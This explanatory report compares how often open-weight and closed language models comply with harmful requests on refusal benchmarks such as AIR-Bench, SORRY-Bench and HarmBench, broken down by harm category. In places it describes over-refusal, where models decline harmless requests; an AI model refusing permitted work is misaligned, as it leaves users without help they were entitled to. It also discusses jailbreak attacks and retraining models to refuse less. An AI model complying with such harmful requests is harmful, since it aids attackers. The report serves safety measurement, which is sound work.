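# Harm categories where open-weight models comply more than closed models

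## What do refusal benchmarks measure, and which models count as open?

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests that researchers send to a language model to measure how often it refuses. The requests range from malware and chemical weapons to scam letters, racist insults and pornography. Most chat models refuse at least some of these because of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when it learns to follow instructions and to refuse. Models from different developers vary greatly in which topics they refuse and how firmly.

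One suspected source of that variation is how the developer releases the model. Some models run on a company's servers, where the company can monitor their use, while others are files that anyone can copy. Once the files are public, the developer loses most of its control over them, so the model's tendency to refuse is often all that prevents a malicious user from getting its help. Benchmarks can partly show whether that tendency is weaker in downloadable models, and for which kinds of harm, provided one knows what their scores count.

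### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever uses its licence permits. A closed model is available only through a service run by the developer or a partner company. Many writers say "open-source" when they mean open-weight, but programmers usually expect open source to include more than the weights, so "open-weight" is the safer term.

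*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a survey of the risks that governments and AI companies name in their rules, explains that people mostly run open models on their own machines, so the developer has no platform on which to enforce its acceptable use policy, the written list of uses it forbids. A company that runs a model as a service can suspend accounts and add a service filter, a separate check outside the model that blocks requests or replies. A test of a closed model may therefore record a refusal that came from the filter.

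The label "open-weight" applies to individual models, not to companies. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its Gemini models closed, and both families appear in the same benchmark results. A model with public weights still counts as open-weight when someone offers it as a service. This includes models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has released weights under a licence and also runs a platform with its own terms of use, even when testers reach them through that platform.

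Open weights also let other people train a model further. For instance, outside teams made Zephyr and Dolphin from models published by the French company Mistral. When a benchmark includes such derivatives among its open-weight models, their average partly reflects choices the original developer didn't make.

### From one request to a category average

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model will comply with requests such as writing a scam letter. Each request is sent to the model, usually with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a service normally places before a conversation). The model generates a reply of up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The request and the reply then go to a judge, the model or person that labels each reply as refusal or compliance. *SORRY-Bench* uses a small Mistral model as the judge, which the researchers trained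 on labels they had written by hand.

The label depends on the content of the reply and very little on its tone. A reply that opens with an apology and warns that fraud is wrong, but then supplies a usable letter, counts as compliance. Gibberish and replies that begin cheerfully but contain nothing useful both count as refusals, so "refusal" here includes some plain incompetence.

Each category contains several requests of the same kind, and a script averages the labels. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The compliance rate is the share that it substantially helps with. Xie and colleagues call this the fulfilment rate. With a yes-or-no judge, the refusal and compliance rates add up to 100%.

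To compare open-weight with closed models, one averages the refusal scores within each group and subtracts. The category gap is the closed models' average minus the open-weight models' average, within one category of harm. A positive gap means that open-weight models comply more, and a negative gap means that closed models do. Here is an invented case with four models and ten requests in each category:

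| Invented model | Type | Fraud requests refused | Hate requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Closed | 9 | 10 |
| B | Closed | 7 | 9 |
| C | Open-weight | 6 | 9 |
| D | Open-weight | 2 | 8 |

On fraud, the closed models average 80% and the open-weight models 40%, a gap of 40 percentage points. On hate, the averages are 95% and 85%, a gap of 10 points. But open-weight model C behaves much more like closed model B than like open-weight model D, and without D the fraud gap would fall to 20 points. A category gap is therefore a poor guide to any single model, and it can change substantially depending on which models are tested.

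A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. Xie and colleagues mention Goody-2, a joke chatbot that declines everything and would get a perfect score. Real models can have a related fault called over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Refusal benchmarks contain few requests that could expose this fault, and researchers measure it with separate tests.

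### AIR-Bench 2024

AIR-Bench 2024 is the largest of the three benchmarks that matter most here, and its categories come from government and company policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* identified 314 risks named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. It then grouped the risks into 45 broader categories, the categories into 16 families, and the families into four domains: System & Operational Risks, Content Safety Risks, Societal Risks, and Legal & Rights-Related Risks.

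Legal & Rights-Related Risks holds 145 of AIR-Bench's 314 specific risks, against 38 for System & Operational Risks. Of the 145, 72 pair a privacy violation with a type of personal data, and another 60 pair a discriminatory act with a protected characteristic. An overall AIR-Bench average therefore leans heavily towards privacy and discrimination, which are rarely what people have in mind when they worry about downloadable models.

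Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned the list into a test, *AIR-Bench 2024*. They had leading language models draft requests for each of the 314 risks, and human experts edited the drafts into 1,873 base requests. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reword these in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority, and people checked the results. The final set has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each risk. Roughly two thirds are reworded versions, so AIR-Bench applies a little more pressure than a plain list of requests would.

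GPT-4o is also the judge, with separate grading instructions for each of the 314 risks. A reply scores 0 if it gives detailed help, even with an ethical disclaimer, 1 if it refuses in any form, and 0.5 if it is ambiguous or goes off topic without refusing. Zeng and colleagues compared these grades with human ones and found a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The SORRY-Bench judge had a kappa of 0.81 with that benchmark's human labels.

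The middle score of 0.5 makes AIR-Bench figures easy to misread. If four replies score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the refusal rate is 50%, because Zeng and colleagues define it as the share of replies that score exactly 1. The average score is 62.5%. The compliance rate is 25%, because the model gave real help only once. At one point Zeng and colleagues treat everything short of a refusal as harmful help, which overstates compliance by the share of replies that scored 0.5.

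### SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues sorted the contents of ten earlier test sets into one classification scheme. They found that fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented, while self-harm and crimes against animals were scarce. An average score over such a set mostly reflects its most common topics. To correct this, they built a test set with ten requests in each of 44 categories, 440 in all.

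The SORRY-Bench categories fall into four domains: hate speech generation (1 to 5), assistance with crimes or torts (6 to 24), potentially inappropriate topics (25 to 39), and potentially unqualified advice (40 to 44). The last two domains are much milder than the word "harmful" suggests. They include legal advice, religious promotion and tips on using dating apps, each weighted the same as terrorism. A high overall compliance rate can therefore partly reflect a model's willingness to help with mild requests, such as questions about a lease. This makes the separate categories far more useful than the total for comparing open-weight and closed models.

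The domain names can also be misleading. "Hate speech generation" includes insults aimed at one person, threats, obscene language and defamation, and only one of its five categories is specifically about insulting social groups.

Xie and colleagues also reworded each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, such as using slang, misspelling words or translating the request, to make 8,800 variants. Their main results, for 56 open-weight and closed models, use the original requests.

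### HarmBench, and the version that HELM runs

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was designed to be a common test for attacks, meaning automated methods that rework a request until a model complies, and for the defences against them. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, written using a summary of four companies' acceptable use policies as a guide. Of these, 200 are ordinary text requests, 100 come with a supporting document, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 include an image.

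Every HarmBench behaviour also belongs to one of seven subject categories: cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation and disinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. These categories cover only a small part of the harms that regulators and companies have listed. Zeng and colleagues found that HarmBench covers 12 of the 45 mid-level categories in their own benchmark.

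The main result in the original design is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model performs the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues measured it for 18 methods on 33 models. One method, a simple direct request, serves as the baseline. The rates for the other 17 methods describe how a model responds to a particular attack, so they are not ordinary compliance rates.

The judging standard deserves a closer look, because it bears on any comparison between strong and weak models. An attempt succeeds if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly. Malware that does not run still counts. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, which is what a refusal test ought to do when some of the models on its list are much smaller than others. Copyright is the exception, since there the reply must actually reproduce the protected text. The judge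 for the other behaviours, a retrained Llama 2 model, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. (That is raw agreement, so it is not comparable with the kappa figures above.)

HELM, Stanford's public evaluation system, runs both AIR-Bench and a simpler form of HarmBench on many models. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, reports that at launch HELM used 321 HarmBench prompts and averaged the scores of two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means safer. The set has since grown to 400 items, the number of text-only behaviours in the original collection, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, which covers 81 models and draws on version 1.17.0 of the HELM results. The same page confirms that HELM sends each request directly, without an adversarial attack. A "HarmBench score" can therefore be either HELM's score or one measured under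 attack, and only HELM's is close to a refusal rate.

The three benchmarks can score the same reply differently. If a model answers the scam request with a paragraph on the history of lotteries, SORRY-Bench counts the reply as a refusal because nothing in it helps a fraudster. The original HarmBench criteria count it as a failed attempt, which is equivalent to a refusal. On AIR-Bench it should get 0.5, and the published refusal rate leaves it out. This difference alone will make a model that tends to ramble look worse on AIR-Bench than on the other two.

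### Matching the categories

The table matches six kinds of harm to the closest categories in each benchmark. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "No match" means the benchmark has no category for that harm, though a broader category may include some requests of that kind.

| Kind of harm | AIR-Bench 2024 | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Security Risks (Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability) | #12 System intrusion and hacking advice; #13 Malware code | Cybercrime & Unauthorized Intrusion |
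| CBRN | Partial: Weapon Usage & Development, which takes in other weapons | No match: inside #18 Illegal crafting, with drugs, bombs and guns | Partial: Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs, which adds illegal drugs and lists no nuclear or radiological weapons |
| Fraud | Fraud; Fraudulent Schemes | #14 Fraud, scams and deception | No match: inside Illegal Activities |
| Misinformation | Mis/disinformation | #28 Fake news; #37 Conspiracy theories; #38 False common knowledge | Misinformation & Disinformation, which adds defamation |
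| Hate | Hate Speech | #2 Insults to social groups; #35 Social stereotypes | No match: inside Harassment & Bullying |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content | #25 Advice on adult content; #26 Sexually explicit content | No match: inside General Harm |

The categories for cybercrime and misinformation match fairly well across all three benchmarks. They don't match for CBRN, where every benchmark mixes the weapons that governments fear most with something else. HarmBench has no separate score for fraud, hate or sexual content, so evidence on those has to come from the other two or from newer tests. The sexual content row leaves out the sexual abuse of children, which AIR-Bench places in a family called Child Harm and SORRY-Bench places in category #20, together with child labour and abduction.

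Category numbers are ambiguous without the name of the benchmark. SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench both number their categories, but #14 is fraud in SORRY-Bench and hate speech in AIR-Bench's list of 45 mid-level categories.

The most likely mistake, though, is to treat AIR-Bench's whole System & Operational Risks domain as cybercrime, because its name sounds as if it covers only computer security. The entry for cybercrime is just one half of the domain, Security Risks. The other half, Operational Misuses, covers tailored advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance, automated decisions about people, and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems. In one Operational Misuses test, models had to decide whether a person with a given financial profile should get a loan. Zeng and colleagues found that most models gave a decision without any caution about using it in real life.

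Suppose one model refuses 90% of the security requests and 30% of the operational ones, while another refuses 50% and 70%. If the two halves carry equal weight, both models score 60% on the domain, yet the second is five times as likely to help with an attack on a computer system. A gap between open-weight and closed models in the domain score could come entirely from requests about loans and medical advice. The AIR-Bench score files that Stanford NLP (2024) hosts include separate tables for all four levels of the scheme, so readers can look up Security Risks by itself.

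## How large is the gap when scores are split by broad kind of harm?

On AIR-Bench in May 2026, closed models scored between 0.10 and 0.21 higher than open-weight models, depending on the domain. Excluding one open-weight model, Mistral Large 3, removes nearly all of that difference. On HarmBench, open-weight models scored lower than closed models with or without Mistral Large 3.

Both sets of scores come from HELM. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, collects them for a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, usually with one model per company. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses scores retrieved on May 31, 2026, and the previous edition used scores from November 3, 2025. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more refusal. Because AIR-Bench awards half points, a gap of 0.10 on that benchmark corresponds only roughly to ten more harmful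 requests answered per hundred.

### AIR-Bench in November 2025

The November edition has four closed and four open-weight models. These are the domain scores that the Future of Life Institute tabulated, followed by group averages calculated from them.

| Model | Release | System & Operational | Content Safety | Societal | Legal & Rights |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
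| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open-weight | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Closed average | | 0.683 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.805 |
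| Open-weight average | | 0.433 | 0.688 | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| **Gap** | | **0.250** | **0.050** | **0.070** | **0.070** |

In System & Operational Risks, for example, the closed scores add up to 2.73 and the open-weight scores to 1.73. Dividing each by four and subtracting gives the gap of 0.25.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI offer the four closed models only as services. *HELM Arabic* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that built HELM, lists Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B as open-weights models. DeepSeek posted R1's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the Chinese company Z.ai did the same with GLM-4.5-Air.

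On these figures, open-weight models complied much more than closed models in one domain and slightly more in the other three. The score for that first domain combines security requests with Operational Misuses, so it is unclear which of the two produced the large gap and whether open-weight models are weak on cybersecurity in particular.

Grok 4 also lowers the closed-model average. In three of the four domains it scored lower than every open-weight model, and in the fourth it was within 0.02 of the lowest. Without it, the closed average in System & Operational Risks rises to 0.81 and the gap to 0.38, while the gap in Societal Risks triples from 0.07 to 0.21. In Societal Risks, Claude and GPT-5 refused far more than any open-weight model and Grok 4 refused far less, so most of the difference cancelled out in the average. The small gaps of November 2025 therefore don't mean that closed and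 open-weight models behaved alike.

### AIR-Bench in May 2026

The groups changed in the next edition. Alibaba's entry was Qwen3.6-max-preview, a closed model, although the company still publishes weights for other Qwen models. Meta's entry, Muse Spark, was also closed and had no HELM score. Mistral appeared for the first time, with Mistral Large 3, which HELM lists as Mistral-large-2512. That left five closed models and three open-weight models with scores.

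| Model | Release | System & Operational | Content Safety | Societal | Legal & Rights |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | Closed | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
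| GLM 5.1 | Open-weight | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Closed average | | 0.802 | 0.814 | 0.890 | 0.918 |
| Open-weight average | | 0.617 | 0.713 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| **Gap** | | **0.185** | **0.101** | **0.213** | **0.175** |
| Open-weight average without Mistral | | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.915 |
| **Gap without Mistral** | | **−0.018** | **−0.046** | **0.010** | **0.003** |

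The same edition records which companies release their leading models' weights, and that record supports the labels here. But it lists Grok 4.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max, while HELM tested Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6-max-preview. Using the record for these three models requires the small assumption that each company kept the same release policy from one version to the next.

In System & Operational Risks, the five closed scores average 0.802 and the three open-weight scores average 0.617. Without Mistral's 0.21, the other two open-weight scores average 0.820, slightly above the closed average. Excluding Mistral has the same effect in Content Safety Risks, and it nearly eliminates the gap in the other two domains.

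Mistral Large 3 has public weights, so its low scores are part of the evidence, and dropping it doesn't reveal the "true" gap. GLM 5.1 affects the average just as much in the other direction. It has the highest score in two domains and ties with GPT-5.5 for the highest in the other two. Dropping GLM 5.1 instead of Mistral widens the gap in System & Operational Risks to 0.35. With only three open-weight models on the list, their average depends mostly on which models were included.

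GLM 5.1's lead also warrants some caution, because some of its refusals on AIR-Bench may come from general over-refusal. It scored only 0.46 on XSTest, a HELM test of whether models can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, while every other model scored at least 0.75. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other non-Mistral model, trails the closed average by 0.10 in both System & Operational and Societal Risks, by 0.06 in Legal & Rights-Related Risks and by 0.01 in Content Safety. These differences are modest, and DeepSeek beats Grok 4.3 by 0.10 in Content Safety.

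### Why the November and May averages are hard to compare

The gap between open-weight and closed models was wider in May than in November in three of the four domains, but the two tables compare different open-weight models. The gap grew from 0.07 to 0.21 in Societal Risks and from 0.07 to 0.17 in the legal domain. In November, the two open-weight models with the highest scores in every domain were Meta's and Alibaba's. By May, neither company had an open-weight model in the comparison, and Mistral, which had the lowest score in every domain, had been added.

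A fairer comparison over time uses only the six companies that appear in both tables and stayed in the same group. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are in the closed group, and DeepSeek and Z.ai are in the open-weight group.

| Models compared | System & Operational | Content Safety | Societal | Legal & Rights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2025, all eight | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| November 2025, without Grok 4 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
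| November 2025, the six companies | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| May 2026, all eight | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| May 2026, without Mistral Large 3 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| May 2026, without GLM 5.1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| May 2026, the six companies | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For those six companies, the gap closed completely in about seven months. DeepSeek's score in System & Operational Risks rose from 0.28 to 0.70, and Z.ai's rose from 0.29 to 0.94. Some of Z.ai's rise may come from a change in model size, because its earlier entry was the lighter "Air" version of GLM-4.5. The open-weight pair caught up with the closed group even though xAI, which is in that group, also improved a great deal, from 0.30 to 0.78.

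An average may not be the right measure, because someone who wants help with a crime will probably look for the model that refuses least. In November 2025, the lowest closed score in System & Operational Risks was Grok 4's 0.30 and the lowest open-weight score was R1's 0.28, so a determined user would have found about as much help from either kind of model. By May 2026, the lowest closed score was Claude Opus 4.7's 0.75, against 0.21 for Mistral Large 3. The gap between the lowest scores therefore grew from 0.02 to 0.54, more than half the scale, while the gap on the six-company measure disappeared. Most open-weight developers on the list had caught up, but Mistral Large 3 was still very compliant and anyone could download it.

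These figures apply only to the models as released. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish, so a user with some technical skill can retrain their models to refuse less.

### HarmBench totals

Open-weight models score worse on HELM's run of HarmBench, and Mistral's models account for less of the difference. The Future of Life Institute's edition describes the benchmark as a measure of jailbreak resistance, but HELM runs it without attacks. The November figures below also come from the Institute.

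| Company | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (closed): 0.98 | GPT-5.5 (closed): 0.99 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed): 0.92 | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed): 0.94 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed): 0.65 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed): 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok 4 (closed): 0.40 | Grok 4.3 (closed): 0.91 |
| Alibaba | No score | Qwen3.6-max-preview (closed): 0.99 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight): 0.66 | No score |
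| DeepSeek | R1 (open-weight): 0.47 | V4 Pro (open-weight): 0.68 |
| Z.ai | No score | GLM 5.1 (open-weight): 0.80 |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Large 3 (open-weight): 0.47 |

In November, the scores of open-weight and closed models overlapped. Llama 4 Maverick narrowly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and R1 beat Grok 4. By May, the scores no longer overlapped. The best open-weight score was 0.80, below the worst closed score of 0.87. The closed models averaged 0.94 and the open-weight models 0.65, a gap of 0.29. Without Mistral, the gap was still 0.20.

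If release status had nothing to do with the scores, the three open-weight models would have a 1 in 56 chance of taking the bottom three of the eight places. That is suggestive, but the eight models aren't a random sample, and one could have looked for patterns on several other tests.

The groups separated mainly because the weakest closed models improved. Grok went from 0.40 to 0.91 and Gemini from 0.65 to 0.87. DeepSeek also improved by 0.21, but only to slightly above Gemini's November score.

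GLM 5.1 tops AIR-Bench but comes below every closed model on HarmBench, and one plausible reason is the mix of requests. AIR-Bench leans heavily towards privacy and discrimination, while HarmBench has far more on subjects like hacking, chemical weapons and misinformation. Copyright may matter too, since a quarter of the text-only behaviours in the original HarmBench ask for copyrighted text. On a set with those proportions, a model that reproduced all the protected text but refused every other request would score 0.75. Scores for each category are needed to see what makes up the 0.20, because the HarmBench total doesn't distinguish a model that helps with malware from one that recites song lyrics.

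The gap almost disappears on some other HELM Safety tests. On AnthropicRedTeam, which uses prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the closed models among the same eight average 0.95 in May 2026 and the open-weight models average 0.96. Even Mistral Large 3 scores 0.90. On SimpleSafetyTests, a short set of plainly dangerous requests, the closed models average 0.98 and the open-weight models 0.90. Because the models are the same in each case, the size of the gap must depend heavily on what the testers ask and how they grade the replies.

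An overall safety average can hide this. HELM Safety's total is the mean of five tests, including BBQ, a quiz about social bias that has little to do with refusing harmful requests. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97 and R1 averaged 0.87. They were 0.45 apart on HarmBench alone, which accounts for 0.09 of the 0.10 difference because each test makes up a fifth of the average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most models from 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to tell leading models apart. In its ranking of models from 2025, Kimi K2 Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes third, behind OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

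### A gap needs disagreement

If nearly every model refuses requests in a category, or nearly every model complies, open-weight and closed models can't differ much on it. SORRY-Bench's 2024 results are old, but they show this well because they cover many models and narrow categories.

Overall, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with under 10% of the requests, while eight models, several of them Mistral's, complied with more than half. Another 27 fell between 20% and 50%. But Xie and colleagues found that the models nearly agreed in some categories. Average compliance was only 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. At the other extreme, most models gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every time.

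The average compliance rate in a category limits how large the gap can be. Suppose a test has equal numbers of open-weight and closed models, and the average compliance rate across all of them is 10%. The gap is largest if the closed models never comply and the open-weight models average 20%, so it can't exceed 20 percentage points. For such a test, the limit is twice the average compliance rate or twice the average refusal rate, whichever is smaller. A category with 50% compliance could therefore have a gap of up to 100 points.

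The gap is small on child-related crimes because developers of both open and closed models have mostly trained them to refuse, and small on legal advice because hardly any developers have. Neither gap helps much in judging whether open weights matter. The gap on fraud is more informative, because Claude 2 refused almost everything in the crime categories while the most compliant models, such as Mistral's, often helped with fraud.

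Scores can vary widely from model to model without a large gap between open-weight and closed models. In AIR-Bench's results for November 2025, scores for Societal Risks ranged from 0.32 to 0.97, but the lowest and highest both came from closed models, and the gap between the two groups was just 0.07.

The contrast between kinds of request persists in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 16 open-weight and closed models 200 harmful prompts, 132 from SORRY-Bench and the rest from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The models complied, fully or partly, 21% of the time. They declined about 95% of requests involving violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice on subjects like medicine and law. Because the models declined nearly all the violent crime requests, any gap between open-weight and closed models in that category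 will be small.

Mistral-based models also account for most of the gap in one set of SORRY-Bench results. Xie and colleagues published overall compliance rates for eight models that they used to study rewording. The two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, complied with 30% and 16% of the original requests, an average of 23%. The six open-weight models averaged 41%, a gap of 18 points. Two of the six were Mistral 7B, at 67%, and OpenChat 3.5, which is built on a Mistral model, at 68%. Without those two, the open-weight average falls to 27.5% and the gap to 4.5 points. One of the remaining four, Google's small Gemma 7B, complied with 18%, less than GPT-4o.

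So a Mistral model was already responsible for most of an open-versus-closed gap two years before the May 2026 scores.

### AILuminate's grades by hazard

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is an independent check on this pattern. It covers 12 hazards, including hate, sexual content, non-violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and grades each system from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* has overall grades for 15 systems from 2024. In this table, "output moderation" means a separate filter checked the model's replies.

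| Grade | Closed | Open-weight | Open-weight with output moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE | |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 24.11 |
| Fair | | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 24.11 | |
| Poor | | OLMo 7B | |

Almost equal numbers of closed and open-weight models received the top two grades. Only open-weight models received lower grades: two from Mistral, and OLMo 7B, a small model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Adding a filter raised both Mistral models from Fair to Good, the same grade as GPT-4o. This removed the visible difference between them and most of the closed models. People who download the weights can run the models without a filter.

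The grading standard changes from hazard to hazard, so the same grade can reflect different violation rates (the share of a system's replies that break the benchmark's rules). MLCommons compares each system with a reference built from the two best-performing open-weight models under 15 billion parameters. A system gets Poor if its violation rate is at least three times the reference rate. On MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* page, the cut-off for Poor is 33.3% for hate and 73.2% for indiscriminate weapons, which implies reference rates of about 11% and 24%.

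| Hazard | Cut-off for Poor | Implied reference violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate | 33.3% | 11% |
| Suicide & self-harm | 44.7% | 15% |
| Non-violent crimes | 55.8% | 19% |
| Violent crimes | 65.1% | 22% |
| Sexual content | 72.3% | 24% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 73.2% | 24% |

These are among the few figures that break down results for good, small open-weight models by hazard. The models broke the rules on weapons and sexual content about twice as often as those on hate. The true rates are probably lower, because MLCommons tuned its judge to avoid missing unsafe replies, which makes it flag some safe ones. The cut-offs include no closed models, so they can't be used to measure the gap between open and closed models.

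They also make the grades hard to compare across hazards, because the same grade can stand for very different amounts of harmful help. A system would be graded Good with a 15% violation rate on hate or a 35% violation rate on weapons, because the Good band runs from 5.6% to 16.7% for hate but extends to 36.6% for weapons.

### Newer and larger comparisons

AILuminate has grown since then, but it doesn't offer a current list of leading open-weight and closed models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested across the family of benchmarks. MLCommons publishes named results for the English and French safety tests, but its draft jailbreak benchmark focuses on open-weight models and withholds their names. MLCommons also lists Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a Llama-based NVIDIA model as systems whose providers prohibited testing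 or asked it to omit the results.

HELM's AIR-Bench leaderboard now covers 66 models, up from the 22 that Zeng and colleagues reported, which is a much better basis for an average than eight. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM went into maintenance on June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will take no new evaluations. The May 2026 scores, retrieved one day earlier, will therefore probably remain the last official HELM snapshot of the leading models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 later that June, too late to be included.

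*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a larger study, does find a wide gap. It compares 46 open-weight and 26 closed models as controllers for a robot that attends to patients. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the open-weight models and 23.7% for the closed ones. Adding or removing one extreme model barely changes a median, so this result doesn't have the weakness of the eight-model averages. The middle half of the closed models also all had violation rates below the open-weight median. The main exception among the closed models was an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%.

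Controlling a medical robot is very different from writing scam letters, so the size of that gap shouldn't be assumed for other harms. The study also covers 46 open-weight models, including many beyond the flagships that the Future of Life Institute selects, and treats model size and release date as separate possible influences on safety. Its median therefore reflects a broad range of downloadable models, while the AIR-Bench averages for May 2026 reflect three of the most prominent ones.

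## Do open-weight models help more with cybercrime and weapons?

Whether open-weight models help more with cybercrime depends on how openly a request states its purpose. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, refuses most requests that openly describe an attack. But in two evaluations it never refused a technical hacking task that didn't state a harmful purpose. In one of those evaluations, a leading closed model refused so often that the testers couldn't finish.

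The best recent evidence on weapons concerns biology. Leading open-weight models answer nearly all of a set of hazardous virology questions that Claude and Grok refuse more than half the time. But some closed models also answer them, and one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, refuses almost every biology prompt in another test, including the harmless ones.

Compliance with cybercrime and weapons requests is hard to test because the same knowledge has legitimate uses. Security teams write attack code to test their own systems, and vaccine researchers work with dangerous viruses. Testers can either state a criminal purpose in the request or ask only for the technical work. For cybercrime, the two methods give such different results that averaging them would hide the main finding.

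### Cybercrime requests with an obvious bad purpose

Zeng and colleagues wrote the AIR-Bench prompts to make the risky intention clear. In their 2024 results, models still refused requests about spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to a particular victim, much less often than requests about breaking into a network. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, refused every request about network intrusion but only half of those about spear phishing.

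Models probably comply with phishing requests because a phishing email looks like ordinary correspondence, so little besides the stated purpose marks the request as harmful. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model, has the same weakness, so the problem isn't limited to open weights. A test with many phishing requests would make most models look worse.

For newer models, the Future of Life Institute lists only a score for the whole System & Operational Risks domain, not one for security. A very high or very low domain score still limits what the security score can be. If security requests make up a third of the domain, GLM 5.1's domain score of 0.94 in May 2026 means that its security score was at least 0.82, even if it lost all the missing points on security. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.21, so its security score was at most 0.63, even if it earned all its points there. Most of the other scores are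 too close to the middle to narrow the range much. Claude Opus 4.7's 0.75, for instance, would fit any security score from 0.25 to 1.

The HarmBench totals allow a similar calculation. If copyright makes up a quarter of HELM's items, it could account for all of the 0.20 that GLM 5.1 lost, but not all of the 0.32 that DeepSeek V4 Pro lost or the 0.53 that Mistral Large 3 lost. In that case, DeepSeek lost at least 0.07 on other subjects and Mistral at least 0.28. Some of those losses may be from cybercrime, but they could also be from misinformation or harassment.

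*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a more direct test. The testers used 30 requests of their own about planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading security software. Each had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, because many cyber tasks are otherwise ambiguous. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

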